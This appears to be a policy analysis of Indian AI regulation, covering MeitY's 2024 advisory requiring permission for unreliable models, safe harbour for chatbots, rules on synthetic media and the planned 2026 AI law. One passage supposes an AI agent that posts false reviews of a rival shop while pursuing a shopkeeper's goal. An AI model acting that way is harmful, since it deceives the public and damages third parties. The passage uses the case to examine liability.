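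### How the government has answered since

Two months before that notice, MeitY had published a different view of AI's place in the law, one that undercuts its own 2023 list. It released the AI Governance Guidelines on 5 November 2025, according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee that drafted them found it unclear how the definition of an intermediary applies to systems that generate data from prompts or even autonomously. It thought Section 79 immunity probably did not cover many systems that generate or modify content, and it recommended amending the IT Act to settle how the law classifies them.

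The committee also favoured graded liability, under which a company's responsibility would depend on its function, the level of risk and its due diligence. This is close to Bal's call for rules proportionate to risk. Good safeguards would count in a developer's favour, though they might only reduce its liability, not remove it. The guidelines are not binding, and the government has not worked out the details. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary published in February, acknowledges that it is still not clear enough how to divide liability among developers, deployers (the businesses that put a model to use) and users.

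The binding rules came on 20 February 2026, when amendments to the IT Rules took effect. They cover "synthetically generated information", which means artificially made or altered audio, images and video that look real and depict a person or event convincingly. Tuli & Co's *AI Regulation In India* (2026) sets out what an intermediary must do if it offers a tool for making such material:

- use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures" to stop users creating or sharing unlawful synthetic content;
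- label the rest prominently, or put a spoken disclosure at the start of audio;
- embed permanent metadata, where technically feasible, that identifies the tool;
- act quickly once it learns of a violation.

The definition leaves out plain text, so these duties would not have applied to the written answers about politicians that prompted Bal's articles, but they do apply to realistic images like those from January. The first duty is close to what Bal wanted because it calls for reasonable measures, so a developer whose good filter fails against a new trick has arguably complied. But "reasonable" is undefined, and MeitY will be the first to interpret it whenever it sends a notice. Jyotishi and Sawant add that a platform does not lose safe harbour merely for using automated tools to remove unlawful synthetic content.

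Rajkotwala and Ghopesh see a deeper problem, which is that MeitY made these rules under the IT Act and cannot use them to widen the Act's definition of an intermediary. If a stand-alone chatbot falls outside that definition, its developer could follow every rule and still have no safe harbour. Neither the ministry nor the company would want to raise this in a dispute with the other, because the ministry wants its rules to apply and the company wants the immunity. But a woman suing the company over a fake image would have good reason to. If she won the point, the company would have paid for the filters and labels without getting the protection they were supposed to bring. Bal's proposal faces the same obstacle, so Parliament would probably have to amend the Act for it to cover many chatbots.

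The government was reviewing the question in 2026 as part of its work on an AI law. Outlook Business, citing Business Standard and The Indian Express, reported that the government was examining whether AI companies should "continue to receive" the protections given to internet intermediaries. This wording implies that they already have those protections, which the 2025 committee doubted. The review reportedly covers synthetic media, ownership of the data that AI systems process, and the liability of developers of advanced models. Jyotishi and Sawant still expect the Digital India Act to introduce graded responsibility.

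The review also covers AI agents, which plan tasks and carry them out with little supervision. Bal's idea of shared creation fits agents less well than chatbots. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to find him more customers, and it posts false reviews of the shop next door. He set the goal, but he did not write the reviews or trick the agent into writing them. Bal's argument for safe harbour depends on the user defeating the safeguards, so it would not protect the agent's developer here.

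## High-risk AI and government approval before release

*Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* covers MeitY's plan to regulate "high-risk" AI in a single bullet point on a slide about online safety. MeitY wanted to define "hi-risk AI systems" and regulate them through a "legal, institutional quality testing framework". The framework would cover algorithmic accountability, meaning that someone can explain a system's decisions and answer for them. It would also cover security weaknesses, including "zero-day" flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, and the AI that companies use to target advertisements and moderate content. The plan does not depend on who counts as the author of a text, and a system that publishes nothing, such as a bank's credit model, may still do a great deal of damage.

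MeitY did not say which systems would count as high-risk. Social networks do ad targeting and content moderation, but the annex to the slides cites a lack of rules for "high risk automated-decision making systems", which sounds more like loans or job applications. MeitY also did not say who would run the tests or what would happen to a system that failed. Another slide mentions "periodic risk assessments by digital entities", so companies might have done some of the checking themselves. If a company only had to test its own product and file the results, the burden would be mostly paperwork. If it had to pass a government test before launch, the test would in effect be a licensing requirement.

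The bullet on AI also doesn't specify when regulation would apply. In the next bullet, on spy-camera glasses and similar devices, MeitY calls for "stringent regulation before market entry". It did not ask for the same control over AI, though the wording of a slide is weak evidence of its intent. In April 2023, a month after the presentation, the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Less than a year later, MeitY told companies to get permission before releasing some AI systems.

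### The advisory of 1 March 2024

The dispute began when someone asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi is a fascist. Gemini's answer referred to his party's Hindu nationalism, its crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities, according to GZERO Media's *A warning from India*. Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, said on X that the answer violated Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and several provisions of criminal law.

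A few days later MeitY sent all "intermediaries / platforms" an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). MeitY told them to make sure that AI on their services did not let users share unlawful content, and did not show bias or threaten the integrity of elections. Companies that wanted to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, software or algorithms to Indian users needed the government's "explicit permission" and had to label the output as fallible. MeitY wanted compliance at once and a report within 15 days, and it warned of prosecution under the IT Act and criminal law.

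The word "unreliable" probably came from the Gemini affair. Chandrasekhar said on 2 March that calling a platform unreliable and under trial was no excuse to escape prosecution, according to a news agency report that ThePrint published as *Govt asks AI platforms to seek approval for deploying under-trial AI*. MeitY had taken the word from a company's excuse and made it a legal category without defining it.

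Start-ups protested. *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (Sinha, 2024) quotes one complaint that the advisory "kills startups trying to build something in the field" and leaves it to giants that can afford testing and approvals. On 4 March Chandrasekhar replied on X that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and not to start-ups. The senior IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, added that the government was targeting AI on social media, not in agriculture or healthcare, according to *India advises pre-approval for new AI deployments by tech firms*. None of these limits appeared in the advisory.

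Chandrasekhar also recast the permission as a kind of insurance. He argued that platforms were already liable if an under-tested system caused harm, and could protect themselves by asking the government first. Sinha asked what law allowed the ministry to offer such protection, and why start-ups should go without it. It was also doubtful that the permission would protect platforms, since a letter from MeitY was unlikely to stop someone defamed by a chatbot from suing.

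It was never clear what a company would have had to do to get permission. Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's Advisory on Deployment of AI Models* mentions a proposal for developers to demonstrate or stress-test their products. The advisory included no pass mark, deadline or right of appeal.

MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the 15-day report, as a comparison by the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan shows. Companies could release unreliable models if they labelled the output and warned users, through a pop-up or similar notice, that it might be wrong. The duties on bias, elections and unlawful content stayed. MeitY reportedly sent the revision to eight of the largest services, including Facebook, YouTube and the Indian social network ShareChat, according to Mondaq's *AI in the Spotlight*. ISAS (2024), a research institute in Singapore,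 read the change as a return to self-regulation.

### Bal's objections

Bal's column on the first advisory appeared on 6 March 2024, nine days before MeitY withdrew the advisory. Her main criticism was that the advisory's validity was in question because it went "well beyond the scope of the IT rules" by seeming to create an "AI governance mandate". This criticism is in the summary under the column's headline, which ThePrint's *2024 MeitY Advisory* page reproduces.

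She was right about the permission requirement. Rule 3(1)(b) covers the content that users share, not the reliability of a company's software, and it gives MeitY no power to approve software. Sinha independently reached the same conclusion that day. He pointed out that the advisory cited no law allowing the government to demand approval, and that an advisory has no statutory force. It can only explain existing duties, and companies had no existing duty to ask permission.

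The criticism applies better to the instruction about bias than to the one about unlawful content, which mostly repeats the rule, although "ensure" is stricter than the rule's "reasonable efforts". MeitY kept the bias instruction when it revised the advisory on 15 March, so the revision addressed only part of Bal's complaint.

The draft amendments of March 2026 were open for comment until 14 April, according to MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026). If the amendments make advisories binding, companies could no longer dismiss them as mere advice. Companies could still argue, as Bal did, that a particular advisory went further than the law allowed, and this argument would matter more because ignoring the advisory would have more serious consequences.

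Bal returned to the subject in an April 2025 column for ThePrint on Grok. She wrote that MeitY had tried to create "a licensing regime for all AI systems in the country", which would have covered even harmless ones, such as customer care bots on food delivery apps. She said this was uncalled for and warned that such policies stifle innovation.

Bal wrongly dates the advisory to 2023 and describes it as a response to deepfakes. MeitY demanded permission in a notice of 1 March 2024, which it called a continuation of its advisory of 26 December 2023. The December advisory did deal with deepfakes, but the duties that SCC Online lists from it cover telling users the rules and stopping prohibited content, and don't mention permission. Bal seems to have conflated the two notices.

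The word "all" is the more important problem, because MeitY asked for permission only for under-tested or unreliable models. Bal's reading is still understandable, because nobody knew which models those were. Every chatbot makes things up occasionally, and the advisory itself referred to the "inherent fallibility" of the output, so a cautious lawyer might well have told a food delivery company to apply. But the ministers said within days that they had large social media platforms in mind. Bal's 2025 column mentions neither their clarifications nor MeitY's decision to drop the requirement after two weeks.

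### A food delivery bot and a loan score

Bal's example is an argument against an overly broad rule, but it does not show that all AI should go unregulated. A law limited to high-risk systems would exempt the delivery bot, as she wanted, and could impose duties other than obtaining government approval before release. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan suggested classifying AI by its risk of harm, as the European Union does, with duties such as record-keeping, human oversight and risk management. Bal might object to those duties because of their cost to small companies, but no known text gives her position on them. A high-risk category for AI would, however, resemble what the Esya Centre's 2019 paper, to which she contributed, proposed for intermediaries.

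Suppose a customer asks a delivery app's bot where his biryani is, and the bot wrongly promises him a refund. He loses a few hundred rupees at most, knows something went wrong, and can complain. Requiring the company to apply to a ministry before releasing the bot would be excessive. It would be enough to tell customers they are talking to software and give them a way to reach a person.

Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which applicants will repay. The model was trained on old loans from a time when the lender turned down most people from certain neighbourhoods, so it gives low scores to new applicants from those neighbourhoods. A woman who would have repaid cannot get a loan to open a shop, and she has no way of knowing that her postal code was the reason. The same thing happens to thousands of others, each of whom sees only their own refusal.

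The March 2024 advisory would have applied more readily to the delivery app's bot than to the lender's model, which is the wrong way round. The delivery app lists other people's restaurants, so it is probably an intermediary for those listings, and its bot is certainly fallible. The lender is hard to call an intermediary because it scores its own customers for its own use. Its model might also be thoroughly tested and very reliable, yet consistently treat the same neighbourhoods unfairly. MeitY should have judged systems by what they could do to people rather than by how finished they were.

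A high-risk category would work for both cases if the law defined it by use. The delivery bot would move into a riskier class if the company let it tell customers with nut allergies which dishes were safe. The same language model could power both services, so a list of high-risk *models* would not work.

To check the loan model, a tester could submit pairs of applications that differed only in the address and compare the scores. The tester could also use past loans to check whether people who had repaid got lower scores in some neighbourhoods than in others. Someone would have to decide how large a gap was acceptable, and the lender would need to repeat the tests whenever it retrained the model. If the model failed, the regulator could require a human to review every refusal until the lender fixed the model, which would be less drastic than a ban.

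MeitY does not have to do any of this itself. The Reserve Bank of India, which supervises banks, set up a committee that published a framework for AI in finance in August 2025. BasisPoint Insight's *Can India's Light-Touch AI Regulation Deliver Brilliance Without the Roulette Risk* describes the framework's pillars on governance, consumer protection and oversight. A financial regulator can recognise a bad loan portfolio, so a general AI law could leave lenders to it and concentrate on systems that have no regulator of their own.

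### Whether to test before release

Chandrasekhar argued for acting early when he said, "Nobody can escape accountability by apologising later." He was defending a bad advisory, but his point is good. A court may act too late to undo the harm, as with the Grok images. Courts also depend on victims to sue, and the woman who wanted to open a shop doesn't know she is a victim. A test before release can find the fault without waiting for her to discover it. It also costs less to fix a model before a thousand branches rely on it.

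Voluntary standards might achieve some of this, since a careful lender would run the paired applications even if no law required it. But the lender that most needs to run them has the least reason to, especially if its unfair model is profitable. Pandey (2026), in *India's Soft Law Approach Towards AI Governance*, finds that India's reliance on voluntary standards leaves gaps in accountability, enforcement and the protection of rights.

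Testing has limits because testers cannot foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose chatbot, and a company may change the model a week after it passes. Tests work best where the task is narrow and the harm is measurable, as with loans. They work badly where officials would be judging opinions, such as a chatbot's answer about whether a prime minister is a fascist, because there is no neutral standard for passing.

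This was the worst feature of the 2024 advisory. The advisory followed an answer that had offended the government, and it gave the government the power to withhold permission. The Wire reported that the minister promoting it was by then a candidate for his party in the coming election. He denied that the government wanted control, but a company waiting for approval would still have had good reason to make its chatbot polite about him and his colleagues. Bal's insistence that officials stay within the IT Rules is most valuable here, because that limit would protect speech as well as start-ups.

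There is a strong case for testing systems like the loan model before release, and this does not require a ministry to issue permits. Parliament could name the risky uses, an independent body could publish the tests, and a company that passed could launch without asking permission. A company that skipped the tests could face a fine. This would be quite different from what Bal criticised in 2024, though a small lender would still find the tests expensive.

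Prior approval can also return informally. In mid-2026 MeitY sent notices to WhatsApp about its username feature, because the ministry feared impersonation and "digital arrest" scams, in which fraudsters pose as police. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, reports that the episode raised the question of whether the government was in effect using safe harbour to approve products before launch. A company that risks its safe-harbour immunity by releasing a feature MeitY has queried may wait for the ministry's approval even if no law requires it. A statute that specified exactly when the government may delay a product would protect companies better than the present arrangement.

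### The AI law that India was planning in 2026

As late as December 2025, the government preferred to rely on existing laws as far as possible, according to Nadkarni. In April 2026 it set up the AI Governance and Economic Group to coordinate policy between ministries, with a committee of experts to advise it. Its position changed quickly in July. On 3 July Krishnan, the ministry's senior civil servant, raised the idea of a separate AI law. He said that new rules under old laws had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, but might not be for newer threats (Kumar 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Six days later he said that the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting.

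On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described it as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, in which technical measures would work alongside legal duties. Vaishnaw said the most important subject would be "safety related to AI use", according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). He spoke at length about deepfakes and said industry would have to take primary responsibility for dealing with AI's risks. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), he told a conference in Delhi on 23 October that those risks now justified a law and that the consultation would begin in the coming weeks.

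The consultation paper did not come out that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to recent developments in advanced AI. The explanation is plausible, since a paper about deepfakes would do little to address the dangers of much more capable models, but the Digital India Act had also missed a series of dates.

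Krishnan thought existing rules had coped with deepfakes, while Vaishnaw gave them as a main reason for new rules. In their reported remarks on the law, neither said which systems would count as high-risk, who would test them, or whether any company would need permission to launch them, so these gaps in the 2023 slide remained. If industry is to take primary responsibility, companies may do much of the testing themselves, though Vaishnaw did not say so.

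Bal is not known to have commented on the planned law. Her March 2024 objection would not apply to it, because Parliament can create an AI governance mandate, while a ministry cannot do so through an advisory. Her complaint about the delivery bots would still apply if the law made every AI company ask for permission, but it would be much weaker if the law regulated the loan model and not the bots.
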